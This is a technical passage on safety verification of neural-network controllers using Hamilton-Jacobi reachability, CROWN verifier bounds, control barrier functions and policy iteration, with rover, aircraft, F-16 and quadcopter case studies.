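Where V_low has kinks, the comparison principle for viscosity solutions replaces this argument, by which the equation with the lower Hamiltonian has the lower solution under suitable conditions. One condition is that both problems have the same final and boundary values, as Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*. Lin and colleagues rely on the theorem that Choi and colleagues prove with a fictitious game. One player picks a velocity from the data and an opponent alters it within the known uncertainty. The opponent's options include the real dynamics, so the real system can't do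 worse than the game.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Lin and colleagues compute U(x) with α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, which is a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. α,β-CROWN came first in the field's annual competition in 2021 and in the latest round, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

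The steep controller from example 2 has just two ReLUs, so its bounds can be worked out by hand:

π(z) = max(0, 10z + 1) − max(0, 10z − 1) − 1

Suppose the cart is at 0 and the position error is at most 0.2 metres, so z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The true commands then range from −1 to 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each ReLU separately. The first ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. The second's input lies between −3 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Combining the extremes gives commands from −2 to 2, a range twice as wide as the true one. A command of 2 would require the first ReLU to output 3 while the second outputs 0, but the first outputs 3 only at z = 0.2, where the second outputs 1.

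CROWN keeps track of this shared dependence on z by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU whose input q lies between a negative number m and a positive number M:

αq ≤ max(0, q) ≤ M(q − m)/(M − m), for any α between 0 and 1

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is already linear over the region and needs no approximation. To bound the command from above, the verifier uses the upper line for the first ReLU and, because the second has a minus sign, the lower line for the second:

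π(z) ≤ ¾(10z + 2) − α(10z − 1) − 1 = (7.5 − 10α)z + 0.5 + α

The right side is a straight line in z, so its maximum is at one end of the interval. With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than interval arithmetic, but with α = 0.75 the line is flat and the bound falls to 1.25. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to this slope, which the verifier chooses by gradient ascent. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

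Splitting the interval at 0 removes the remaining error. For z ≥ 0 the first ReLU's input is positive, so that ReLU equals 10z + 1 exactly. The upper bound becomes 10(1 − α)z + α, which is 1 for α = 1. For z ≤ 0 the second ReLU outputs zero, and the upper line for the first gives a bound of 5z, which is at most 0. The larger of the two bounds is 1, the true maximum. Verifiers repeat such splits wherever the bounds are too loose, a procedure called branch and bound.

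A verifier can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input. On the side where 10z + 1 ≥ 0, the upper line for the second ReLU gives π(z) ≥ 7.5z − 0.5. Over the whole interval this bound is as low as −2, although z cannot be below −0.1 on this side. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this limit on z without a slower linear-programming solver, by adding the term −β(10z + 1) to the lower bound. If β ≥ 0, the term is never positive on this side, so the bound stays valid. With β = 0.75, z cancels and the bound rises from −2 to −1.25.

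Every α between 0 and 1 and every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop whenever its time runs out. Stopping early makes U(x) wider than necessary, but the tube remains sound.

Wider bounds do not always enlarge the tube. In example 2, an error of 0.2 metres can make the controller drive the cart toward the failure set from any position to the right of −0.2, so the tube's boundary moves from about 0 to about −0.2. The crude interval bounds give the same boundary to within about a hundredth of a millimetre, because they overestimate the highest command only to the right of −0.1, where the states are already in the tube. Extra verification time is therefore most useful for states near the boundary.

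### A rover driving in the dark

The rover study is based on Endurance, a NASA concept for a rover that would drive long distances through the lunar night. The rover estimates its motion by comparing camera images, and this estimate drifts in the dark. Lin and colleagues let the error bounds grow by 0.1 metres per second in each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The rover travels at 1 m/s, steers by setting its turn rate, and must avoid round obstacles on the way to a goal.

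The experiment compared a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimizing a short plan, with a neural network trained to imitate it. The model predictive controller's commands were stored on a grid, so the program finds the range of possible commands by checking every entry within the error bounds. For the network, α,β-CROWN supplies the range.

The turn rate is the rover's only control, so U(x) is an interval. Because the turn rate enters the dynamics linearly, the worst command is at one end of that interval. If the ends are exact, some allowed error produces that command, and H_low equals H_π. Searching over U(x) therefore adds no slack to the Hamiltonian for the stored controller, and for the network the only slack comes from the verifier.

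The grid has 100 values for each of the two position coordinates, the heading and the time. Time is included because the error bounds change with it. Bounding the network at these 100 million points took about 30 minutes on one GPU, or 18 microseconds per point, which leaves little time for branch and bound. Solving the equation took another 20 seconds.

The network's tube was larger than the stored controller's at every horizon. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network's imperfect imitation of the original controller and the verifier's loose bounds. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Running the verifier longer near the boundary would help separate the two causes, because extra time tightens the bounds without changing the imitation.

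### Random errors and worst-case errors

Lin and colleagues also tested the stored controller in simulation. From each grid state, they ran 10,000 trajectories with randomly drawn errors and recorded the lowest safety value. The resulting tube omitted many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi solution included.

More runs would not have helped much, since the estimates had stopped changing after about a tenth of them. The worst errors push the rover in a consistent direction, which random errors almost never do. If one error component takes 50 independent values during a run, the chance that all of them have the required sign is about 10⁻¹⁵. The estimates had therefore stabilized while still far from the worst case.

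For the stored controller, Lin and colleagues simulated actual collisions using the errors that minimize the Hamiltonian. This method does not fully apply to the network, because if the verifier's interval is too wide, the worst command in it may be one that no allowed error produces. A predicted collision is then unconfirmed until the designer finds errors that cause it.

### A schedule for the headlights

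The rover can save energy by leaving its headlights off for as long as is safe. To find this time, Lin and colleagues first computed the tube without perception error, which describes a rover with its lights always on. They then treated this tube as the failure set of a second problem, in which the error grows with time. The rover can safely drive in the dark until the earliest moment when the worst errors could bring it into that set.

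When its lights come on, the rover has an exact estimate of its state, so it can look up this time and set a timer. In simulations from starting states that had led to collisions in the dark, the schedule kept the rover safe with both controllers. The lights had to come on slightly earlier with the network, as expected from its larger tube. With either controller, the rover still drove in the dark for significant periods.

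The schedule assumes that the headlights remove the error completely, and it depends on the horizon of the error-free tube. If that tube covers only a few seconds, it doesn't rule out a later collision, even with the lights on. A longer horizon would solve this if the tube stops growing.

### Limits of the guarantee

For the aircraft, the guarantee holds only while the errors stay within bounds measured on test images. At the camera studies' rate of 25 images per second, a 20-second run uses 500 images. If the errors on 0.32 percent of images exceed the bounds, a run will have 1.6 such images on average. A single bad image rarely matters, since its command lasts only a twenty-fifth of a second. But large errors may come in clusters, as when the aircraft passes a misleading marking, and a percentage over all test images doesn't reveal this. The rover's error bounds are assumed rather than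 measured, so its results demonstrate the method but don't establish how safe a particular rover would be.

As in the camera studies, the verifier computes U(x) only at the grid nodes, which also leaves a gap between them. A designer could close this part of the gap by widening each error box by half the grid spacing, so that U(x) covers every state in the surrounding cell. For the rover, this would add about 0.10 and 0.05 metres in position and 0.032 radians in heading. The heading term alone equals 1.6 seconds of drift in the dark, so the wider boxes would noticeably enlarge the tube.

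The error in the solver's approximation of V would remain. For discrete-time systems, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the value function that account for the discretization of the state space. Extending a guarantee to the points between grid nodes can shrink the recovered safe set. Oh and colleagues learn unknown dynamics from data and offer two safety margins, a larger one that holds over the continuous region and a smaller one that holds only on the solver's grid. In their test at 90 percent confidence, the larger margin recovered 63.0 percent of the true safe set and the smaller one recovered 74.6 percent.

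With several controls, a box also doesn't capture how the commands depend on each other. Suppose a network always gives two thrusters opposite commands between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero, but the box contains the corner where both commands are 1, so the analysis would include a push the network never produces. Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the box with the convex hull of the possible commands, which is tighter but takes more computation. In this example, the hull is a line segment on which the commands sum to zero.

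Rounding is a smaller concern. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks they verify run in finite precision. The difference could matter for a state whose value is extremely close to zero, but for the aircraft and the rover, the gaps between nodes are far larger than the rounding error.

### A filter that acts at run time

Rober, Rose and How (2026) object in *GUARDIAN* that RoVer-CoRe depends on a closed-loop model, which is hard to obtain for complicated control pipelines. They also note that attacks of unknown form are hard to include in an analysis done before deployment.

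The first objection is weaker against the two case studies, which replace the camera and estimator with x + e and require only the controller and the error bounds, than against controllers with memory. For example, the original indoor robot's command depended on the plan it was following as well as its current state. To represent this exactly, a designer would have to add the stored plan to the state, and the grid would soon become too large.

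GUARDIAN leaves the controller outside the analysis and checks its commands during operation. At each step, a verifier bounds the estimator's output over all images within the assumed attack strength of the current one. Adding the estimator's ordinary error gives a box that contains the true state. The filter then checks whether the planned command would keep V at or above zero from every state in the box, under the worst disturbance. If not, it replaces the command with the one with the best worst case. This V is the value function with a free control, computed in advance.

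Rober and colleagues tested the filter on the taxiing aircraft with an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without the filter, but with it, the aircraft and all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the computed boxes stayed on the runway. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, well within the 0.1-second control interval.

The proof behind GUARDIAN has demanding assumptions of its own:

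- The strength of the attack must have a known limit, and so must the estimator's error on images without an attack. The second limit comes from calibration after training, so it raises the same question as RoVer-CoRe's test images.
- The theorem covers a single control input that enters the dynamics linearly. The value function must also be smooth near the boundary of the safe set.
- One direction of control must be safe for all the possible states near that boundary. If the box reaches close to both edges of the runway, a left turn might save the aircraft at one edge and endanger it at the other. The filter has to check at run time that the box is small enough, and the proof gives no guarantee when it isn't.

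GUARDIAN also differs from RoVer-CoRe in that it protects a system by overriding the controller, which the operator must be willing to allow. RoVer-CoRe identifies the states from which the original controller does not need to be overridden.

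## A fighter-jet model and the value function of a nominal policy

GUARDIAN's filter relies on a value function with a free control, which a grid solver can compute only for systems with few state variables. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) instead built a filter from the value function of a fixed policy. They trained a network to approximate this function from simulated runs, which let them handle an F-16 fighter jet model with 16 state variables. A grid for this model would need 10¹⁶ nodes even with only ten per variable.

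### The policy's value over an unlimited horizon

A filter has to keep the system safe for as long as it runs, so So and colleagues let the horizon grow without limit. The value of a state is then the closest approach over all future time:

V(x) = inf over τ ≥ 0 of l(ξ(τ))

V no longer depends on t, so the time derivative drops out of the closed-loop equation:

min{ ∇V·f(x, π(x)), l − V } = 0

The paper writes this equation with the opposite signs. Its constraint function is −l, its value function is the largest constraint value along the run, and positive values mark unsafe states. It also treats a state with V = 0 as safe, because a run from there reaches the boundary of the failure set but does not enter its interior.

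For the car that brakes at 2.5 m/s², with no disturbance, V = s − v²/5. If the car brakes at u instead, V changes at the rate −v + (2v/5)u. This rate is zero at u = 2.5, as the equation requires, and positive if the car brakes harder.

### Why this value function is a barrier function

A control barrier function is a continuously differentiable function b that is negative inside the failure set and that some available control can always keep from falling too fast:

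b(x) < 0 wherever l(x) < 0

max over u of ∇b·f(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x)) wherever b(x) ≥ 0

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(b) = kb, this is the same limit that Vats and colleagues place on how fast V can fall, and it keeps b from crossing zero.

The stationary equation gives both conditions. Neither of its two entries can be negative, so V ≤ l, and V is negative wherever l is. The other entry gives ∇V·f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0. Since π(x) is one of the available controls, wherever V ≥ 0

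max over u of ∇V·f(x, u) ≥ ∇V·f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0 ≥ −α(V(x))

The argument holds for every α, and it never requires control beyond the actuators' limits because π stays within them. Handwritten barrier functions often require more control than the actuators can supply. For the car, b = ks − v would limit the speed to k times the distance from the wall. At b = 0, keeping b from falling takes a deceleration of at least kv, and with k = 1 per second the brakes cannot supply this above 5 m/s.

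Earlier methods trained a network to satisfy the two conditions at sampled states and needed a set of states labelled safe. No valid barrier function could match the labels if too many states were labelled safe, and the filter became overcautious if too few were. The value function avoids this problem because the policy's runs determine which states are safe.

### From the value function to a filter

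The filter takes the command of any other controller and applies the closest available u that satisfies

∇V·f(x, u) ≥ −α(V(x))

If u enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, a small optimization problem a computer can solve at every control step. For the car with α(V) = kV, the condition becomes u ≥ 2.5(1 − kV/v). Suppose the driver never brakes, the speed is 10 m/s and k is 1 per second. The filter does nothing until V falls to 10, which happens 30 metres from the wall. It then brakes gradually harder, but never above 2.5 m/s² while V is positive.

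The policy π satisfies the condition at every state where V ≥ 0, so the filter always has a command to fall back on. So and colleagues conclude that the filtered system stays safe when it starts from any state from which π would have kept it safe, whatever the other controller commands. A fixed-policy analysis therefore leads to a filter at least as safe as the policy, even though the equation does not optimize over the control.

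### Jumps and kinks in V

So and colleagues state their theorem for any policy, but V may lack the smoothness that the definition requires. Over an infinite horizon, it may not even be continuous. The steep controller from example 2, π(x) = clip(10x, −1, 1), shows this with ẋ = u and failure at x ≥ 1. A cart that starts at or to the left of 0 never fails, so V = 1 − x there. A cart that starts anywhere to the right of 0 eventually fails and keeps moving right, so V has no lower bound. When the filter checks a controller that always commands u = 1, the condition to the left of 0 is u ≤ k(1 − x), because the slope of V there doesn't reflect the jump at 0. The cart can therefore cross 0 at a positive speed and leave the policy's safe set.

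If V is continuous, most of the theorem still holds. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) replace the gradient in the barrier condition with the slopes of smooth functions that touch b from above, as in the definition of viscosity solutions. For the system they consider, b = 1 − |x| passes this weaker test despite its kink at 0. They show that a continuous function passes if and only if it provides a safety guarantee. With α(b) = kb, the guarantee is that from any state x with b(x) > 0, and for any θ below 1, some control signal keeps b at or above θ·b(x)·exp(−kt).

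A continuous V passes the test at every kink. Suppose a smooth function φ touches V from above at x. V never falls along the policy's trajectory from x, and φ equals V at x and is never below it, so φ cannot initially fall along the trajectory either. Hence ∇φ·f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0, and the single command π(x) works for the gradient of every such φ.

The filter may not be a well-behaved feedback rule at a kink, because the quadratic program needs one gradient and a kink has several candidates. Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity stands in the corner between walls at x = 0 and y = 0, and π is to stand still. Then V = min(x, y), which has a kink along the diagonal. A program that uses the slope (1, 0) there limits motion toward one wall but not the other. A moment later the robot is off the diagonal and the other limit applies, so the command can switch rapidly back and forth. Using a separate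 value function for each wall avoids this, and π satisfies all the resulting conditions at once.

*Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) includes a proposition that is useful for a loop whose controller is already in place. If the dynamics are continuous, a locally Lipschitz barrier function has to satisfy its inequality only where it is differentiable. A filter whose command jumps at a kink does not meet this continuity condition. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) give conditions under which a quadratic program of this kind, combined with a control objective, produces a Lipschitz controller. A safe Lipschitz controller does not always exist. Hirsch and colleagues point out that if the only available controls for ẋ = u are −1 and 1, every Lipschitz controller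 is constant and eventually drives the system out of the interval between −1 and 1.

### Training from rollouts

To train the network, So and colleagues simulate the policy for a time T from many starting states x₀. For each run they store the starting state, the smallest l along the way and the final state x_T. The exact value function satisfies

V(x₀) = min{ smallest l up to T, V(x_T) }

and the training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. The network's own estimate at x_T stands in for the rest of the run, so short simulations can teach it about long horizons.

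This equation has unwanted solutions. Any constant below every value of l satisfies it, and a negative constant marks every state as unsafe. So and colleagues remove these solutions with a discount rate λ, which changes the stationary equation to

min{ ∇V·f(x, π(x)) + λ(l − V), l − V } = 0

A constant below l now makes both entries positive, so it no longer solves the equation. Training starts with a small λ and reduces it to zero, because the discounted value function need not be a barrier function.

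In the car example, discounting makes states look safer than they are, because a metre covered after time t counts as only exp(−λt) metres. At 10 m/s the policy needs 20 metres to stop. With λ = 0.5 per second, the boundary V = 0 lies at 11.4 metres, and holding V at zero there would take 5.8 m/s² of braking, more than the car can supply. With λ = 0.05 per second, the boundary lies at 18.7 metres and the required braking is 2.8 m/s², which is within the car's limit. At this lower discount rate, the discounted function is a valid barrier function up to about 80 m/s, and its safe set is larger than the policy's own.

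So and colleagues stress that the trained network guarantees nothing until someone verifies the barrier condition. Its smooth tanh activations make it differentiable everywhere, but it can still violate the condition, for instance where it rounds off a kink in the true V. High rewards don't rule out such violations. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and used the learned values as barrier functions. Their plainest network produced a policy with an average return of 493, close to the best variant's 500, but its barrier function met the conditions at only 48 percent of sampled states.

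How much these violations matter depends on the controller being filtered, because it determines which actions the filter has to evaluate. In the camera-based navigation tests of *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025), every learned barrier function performed poorly with a simple goal-seeking controller, but the paper's own method had no collisions with controllers that imitated recorded behaviour. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a related weakness in filters that use camera images, in which a value function trained on data from a cautious safety policy learns little about the states another controller reaches and the actions it takes.

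Some learned barrier functions can be verified. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) labels states by simulating a braking policy, trains a barrier function on the labels, and uses CROWN to bound the function and its gradient over whole boxes of states.

### From a double integrator to the F-16

So and colleagues compared their filter with two other learned barrier functions, a hand-designed barrier function, a filter that optimizes a short plan, and, where the dynamics were polynomial, a method based on convex optimization. All the networks had three layers of 256 neurons.

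The simplest test was a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control, which had to stay within one unit of the origin. Every method kept the point safe when starting from some states, but only the policy-based filter both covered nearly all the states from which any controller could keep it safe and avoided unnecessary interventions. Its advantage was larger on a Segway, which had to stay upright and within two units of the origin. In both tests, the filter had to correct a controller that applied no control, which was not the policy used in training.

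The F-16 model has 16 state variables and three controls. So and colleagues left the throttle to a simple separate controller because it enters the dynamics nonlinearly, and they required the altitude to stay within fixed limits. The nominal policy commanded the jet to dive nose-first into the ground. The filter kept the jet safe from a much larger region of starting states than the other methods did. This result shows that the training scales to 16 dimensions, but the simulated runs covered only a two-dimensional slice of the state space and give little evidence about safety across the other 14 dimensions.

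### Policy iteration

A poor policy gives a small safe set, and the theorem guarantees only that the filter will do no worse than that policy. Policy iteration aims to do better by repeatedly computing the value function of the current policy and using its gradient to choose a better one. For the car, V rises fastest at full braking, u = 5. The value function of full braking is s − v²/10, which is optimal, so one round is enough.

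So and colleagues use a gentler improvement step, taking the filtered controller as the next policy. They hope, but do not prove, that its safe set will be larger. With an exact V and α(V) = kV, this step would not enlarge the car's safe set. From a state with V < 0, the filter requires V to rise at the rate −kV, so V approaches zero but never reaches it. When the car stops, V equals s, so s is negative and the car has already hit the wall.

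In practice the safe set did grow. After two rounds on the double integrator, it covered almost every state that any controller could keep safe. The discount may be part of the reason, since it can move the boundary beyond the policy's own safe set, as it does for the car at λ = 0.05. This would fit So and colleagues' observation that a nonzero discount helps when the starting policy is far from optimal.

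So and colleagues tested the procedure most thoroughly on two simulated quadcopters with 12 state variables and four controls. The quadcopters had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid an obstacle that could move faster than they could. The starting policy flew them in circles and ignored both requirements. Two rounds of the procedure brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90 percent lower than with the next best method. They also flew two real drones with this kind of filter, using a walking robot as the obstacle.

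### How each improvement can cost regularity

Tang and colleagues explain why policy iteration may break down in continuous time. They study costs that add up along the trajectory, at a rate c(x, u), plus a final cost. Let J be the total cost under the current policy π. It solves a fixed-policy equation,

∂J/∂t + c(x, π) + ∇J·f(x, π) = 0

and the next policy chooses, at each state, the u that minimizes c(x, u) + ∇J·f(x, u).

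J should be Lipschitz so that ∇J exists almost everywhere and the new policy makes sense. For J to be Lipschitz, the current policy should be Lipschitz. But that policy came from the gradient of the previous J, so that gradient also had to be Lipschitz. Each further round adds another such requirement, until the first J has to be smooth, which it usually isn't.

This argument assumes that the best control varies smoothly with the gradient. In safety problems with bounded controls, one round can make the policy discontinuous. For example, take ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1 and an obstacle that covers the positions within 0.5 of 0. If the policy is to stand still, V = |x| − 0.5, and the control that raises V fastest is sign(x). This new policy jumps at 0, and its trajectories from 0 are not unique.

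Tang and colleagues repair the iteration by replacing the gradient with a difference between neighbouring points a distance h apart, which exists for any function. They also add a viscosity term, Nh times the discrete second derivative. In one dimension, the terms with J at the two neighbours become

(N/h + f/(2h))·J(x + h) + (N/h − f/(2h))·J(x − h)

If N is at least half the largest speed, neither coefficient is negative. Raising J at one point then cannot lower the computed cost at another, so no round makes the policy worse.

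For a fixed h, the iteration converges exponentially, with the bound on the squared error halving each round. But the bound starts from a constant of order exp(C·exp(CT)/h), so it becomes informative only after a very large number of rounds. The viscosity term adds a separate error of at most C·exp(CT)·√h. Making this second bound ten times smaller requires an h 100 times smaller, which means a million times as many grid points in three dimensions.

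Cho and Kim (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Stationary Discounted Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations*, extend the method to infinite horizons with a discount rate λ. In d dimensions, each round multiplies the bound on the error by

(2dN/h)/(λ + 2dN/h)

which is below 1 but approaches 1 as h or λ shrinks. They obtain the √h bound if λ exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state. They also show that √h is the best possible rate for this scheme, with a system that never moves and has a cost of min(|x|, 1). That system has only one control, so there is nothing to improve. The whole error comes from the viscosity term rounding off the kink at 0, and it would also appear in a fixed-policy computation that used the same term.

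In Cho and Kim's one-dimensional test with h = 0.0075, the iteration reduced the error by a factor of a million in 13 rounds, while the theory could guarantee this only after 4,106. That problem has a smooth solution, and its discretization error fell in proportion to h instead of √h. In a two-dimensional test, they used a neural network to evaluate the policies, and in nine of ten rounds the computed cost increased somewhere in the domain. They had also stopped prescribing the values at the edge of the domain, so the test doesn't show which change was responsible.

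Neither analysis covers the iteration that So and colleagues use. Their value function measures the worst moment along the trajectory rather than summing over all of it, and they don't know whether the convergence results carry over. They also reduce the discount to zero, and Cho and Kim leave the undiscounted case open.

### Restoring the disturbance

So and colleagues assume an accurate model without disturbances. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) adds disturbances back by defining V as the closest approach under the worst disturbance. The single command π(x) then satisfies ∇V·f(x, π(x), d) ≥ 0 for every allowed d. A filter that needs this stronger property must also check the command it chooses against every allowed d.

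Knoedler and colleagues compute V during operation instead of training a network. At each control step, they simulate the policy from the current state under sampled disturbance signals, take the worst result, and differentiate it to get ∇V. Changing the model or the disturbance bounds requires no retraining.

The simulations have to end at some time T. Knoedler and colleagues prove that, without a disturbance, the resulting function is still a barrier function if every run from a state rated safe makes its closest approach before T. For the braking car at 10 m/s, 4 seconds is enough. On an undisturbed Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds made some unsafe states look safe, while 10 seconds gave nearly the same safe set as 30.

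Time steps cause a less obvious error. A vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² from 1.4 m/s travels 0.98 metres before it stops, and the slope of this distance with respect to the starting speed is 1.4. A simulation with one-second steps gives a maximum distance of 0.9 metres, which is 8 percent too low, but a slope of 1, which is 29 percent too low. The filter depends on that slope, so Knoedler and colleagues fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the computed values of l. The error in the slope then shrinks with the cube of the time step, and in this example it is zero.

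The main weakness is still that a finite sample of disturbances can miss the worst case, as with the rover's random perception errors. Drawing some samples from the corners of the disturbance range helps, because the worst disturbance often lies there, but it gives no guarantee against signals outside the sample.

In simulations of a one-fifth-scale racing car, the controller without a filter had 4.53 collisions per lap and a crash rate of 80 percent. Adding the policy-based filter without disturbances reduced these to 1.23 and 12 percent, and including disturbances reduced them to 1.13 and 9 percent, so most of the improvement came from adding the filter.

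The disturbance mattered more on a real quadcopter, where it represented errors in a simple model of the vehicle. The filter used 64 disturbance signals over five seconds and ran 100 times per second on a laptop. With α(V) = 5V, it avoided the obstacle on all six test trajectories, while the version without disturbances collided on all six. That version was safe only with a smaller α, which makes the filter intervene earlier. A designer would have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

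## How far a computed tube can be trusted

Grid solvers and trained networks only approximate V, and where the approximation is too high, an unsafe state can look safe. The size of this error depends on the method and on how steep the policy is. Some methods bound the error well enough to produce a tube that contains every unsafe state.

### How a grid solver works

To step backward in time, a solver needs the slope of V at each node. Without a disturbance, it can use upwind differencing, as in the camera studies, and pick a neighbour by the direction of motion. With a disturbance, the direction of motion may depend on d, and the worst d depends on the slope. At a kink, the left slope p⁻ and the right slope p⁺ can imply opposite directions.

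The Lax-Friedrichs scheme avoids this choice. It puts the average of the two slopes into the Hamiltonian and adds a smoothing term, the dissipation:

Vᵢ(t − ε) = min{ lᵢ, Vᵢ(t) + ε·[ H_π(xᵢ, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + α(p⁺ − p⁻)/2 ] }

Here ε is the time step and α sets the amount of smoothing. With one state variable, node spacing Δx and a known velocity fᵢ, the second entry becomes

(1 − αε/Δx)·Vᵢ + (α + fᵢ)·ε/(2Δx)·Vᵢ₊₁ + (α − fᵢ)·ε/(2Δx)·Vᵢ₋₁

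The three weights add up to 1, and none is negative if α is at least |fᵢ| and ε is at most Δx/α. The scheme is then monotone, meaning that raising a stored value never lowers a computed one, as with Tang and colleagues' viscosity term. With several state variables, each has its own αⱼ, which must be at least the largest |fⱼ(x, π(x), d)|, and the sum of αⱼε/Δxⱼ over all the variables must be at most 1.

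Fixing the policy reduces the dissipation, because α no longer has to cover commands that the policy never gives. For the car's speed, α must be 6 m/s² if any braking command is allowed, but only 3.5 m/s² under the half-braking policy. Less dissipation blurs V less and allows longer time steps.

Practical solvers often give up monotonicity for accuracy. The solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) uses Lax-Friedrichs dissipation, keeps αε/Δx at or below 0.75, and computes each slope from six cells with a fifth-order formula. Such formulas are much more accurate where V is smooth, but they make the scheme non-monotone, so the standard convergence theorem doesn't apply.

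### Convergence and its limits

A theorem by Crandall and Lions bounds the error of a monotone scheme by C√ε when the grid spacing shrinks along with the time step. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* cites this theorem but points out that ordinary grid solvers still don't guarantee a conservative tube.

A rough argument shows where the square root comes from and how the policy affects C. The weights in the scheme act like probabilities, so the solver in effect averages over a random walk that follows the loop on average but scatters around it. Over a horizon T, the scatter reaches about √(αΔxT). The loop can magnify it by exp(LT), where L ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π, and l turns the resulting distance into an error in V:

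error ≈ L_l·exp(LT)·√(αΔxT)

The policy's Lipschitz constant therefore appears in the exponent, as it does in the bound on the slope of V. For the steep controller of example 2, the nodes must be about 2×10⁻²⁰ metres apart for this estimate to fall to 0.1 metres.

Actual errors are usually much smaller. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compared the boundaries of two computed sets that should agree, on grids with 50 to 300 nodes per variable. On the finest grid, the largest difference was 0.0017 in normalized units, less than the grid spacing. This is good evidence of convergence, but the comparison would not reveal an error common to both computations.

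Even a small numerical error can make an unsafe state look safe. In example 1, with half a second left and no disturbance, V is a straight line to the right of 0, so the solver computes its slope exactly and the only error comes from the time steps. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the solver multiplies 1 + x by 1.05 ten times, a factor of 1.629. The true factor is exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649, so the solver places the tube's boundary at 0.228 instead of 0.213. A cart that starts at 0.22 is outside the computed tube but ends about a centimetre inside the failure set.

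If the error is known never to exceed E, a designer can get a sound tube by counting every state with a computed value of E or less as unsafe. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses such a margin for a method based on random sampling. Its E is the sum of four sources of error, three of which shrink with more computation, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. For a grid, it is hard to find an E small enough to leave any safe states.

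### What happens between the nodes

A solver can compute the exact value at every node and still give the wrong tube. In example 2, with nodes 0.1 metres apart and one of them at x = 0, a solver that uses upwind differencing finds the correct values of 1 at x = 0 and −1.1 at x = 0.1. Interpolating between them puts the tube's boundary at x = 0.048 metres, but the true boundary is less than 0.002 millimetres from 0. One millimetre to the right of 0, the interpolated value is 0.98 and the true value is −0.64.

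In that example the nodes at least reveal that the command changes. A narrower feature can escape the grid entirely. Suppose ẋ = π(x), the failure set is x ≥ 1, the horizon is 3 seconds, and the network commands 0.5 m/s everywhere except between the nodes at 0 and 0.1. There, three ReLUs produce a spike:

π(x) = 0.5 + 100·[ max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.05) + max(0, x − 0.1) ]

The command rises from 0.5 m/s at one node to 5.5 m/s halfway to the next, then returns to 0.5 m/s at the next node. The solver uses only the values at the nodes, so it treats the speed as constant and places the boundary at −0.5. The cart actually crosses the gap between the nodes in 0.048 seconds instead of 0.2, so the true boundary is at −0.576.

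The network's Lipschitz constant, L_π, limits how much the command can vary between grid nodes. If every state is within ρ of a node, the command there differs from the nearest node's command by at most L_π·ρ, and the velocity by at most L_u·L_π·ρ. A designer can treat the velocity difference as an added disturbance by subtracting L_u·L_π·ρ·‖∇V‖ from the Hamiltonian. In the example, L_π is 100 and ρ is 0.05, so the disturbance bound is 5 m/s, which equals the height of the spike.

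Adding the same disturbance at every node would be far too pessimistic, because the cart could then move at 5.5 m/s for all 3 seconds, which would push the boundary to −15.5. With a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell, only the cell with the spike gets the extra 5 m/s, and the boundary moves to −0.591, within 2 centimetres of the true one. The wider error boxes suggested for the rover would serve the same purpose.

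These corrections account for the commands between nodes but not the solver's error in V. A method that computes bounds for whole cells can account for both.

### Sound bounds for whole cells

Tabbara and colleagues work in discrete time, where a system in state x under control u moves to F(x, u) after one step. They divide the state space into cells and bound l over each cell s from below by l_low(s) and from above by l_high(s), which are the value of l at the cell's centre minus and plus L_l times the cell's half-width.

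For each cell s and each control, the method computes where the cell's centre goes in one step and draws a box around that point. The box's half-width is the cell's half-width times the Lipschitz constant of F, so the box contains the next state of every point in the cell. Every cell the box touches is a successor of s. One extra cell stands for everything outside the grid and counts as failure.

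Starting from l_low and l_high, the algorithm updates both bounds repeatedly:

V_low(s) ← min{ l_low(s), max over u of min over successors s′ of V_low(s′) }

V_high(s) ← min{ l_high(s), max over u of max over successors s′ of V_high(s′) }

These formulas are for avoiding a failure set over an unlimited horizon. The values can only fall, and they come from a finite list, so they stop changing after finitely many rounds of updates. If V_low is then positive, the whole cell is safe. If V_high is zero or negative, the whole cell is unsafe, provided the system has only the finitely many controls the algorithm tried. The algorithm splits the remaining cells along their longest side and starts again.

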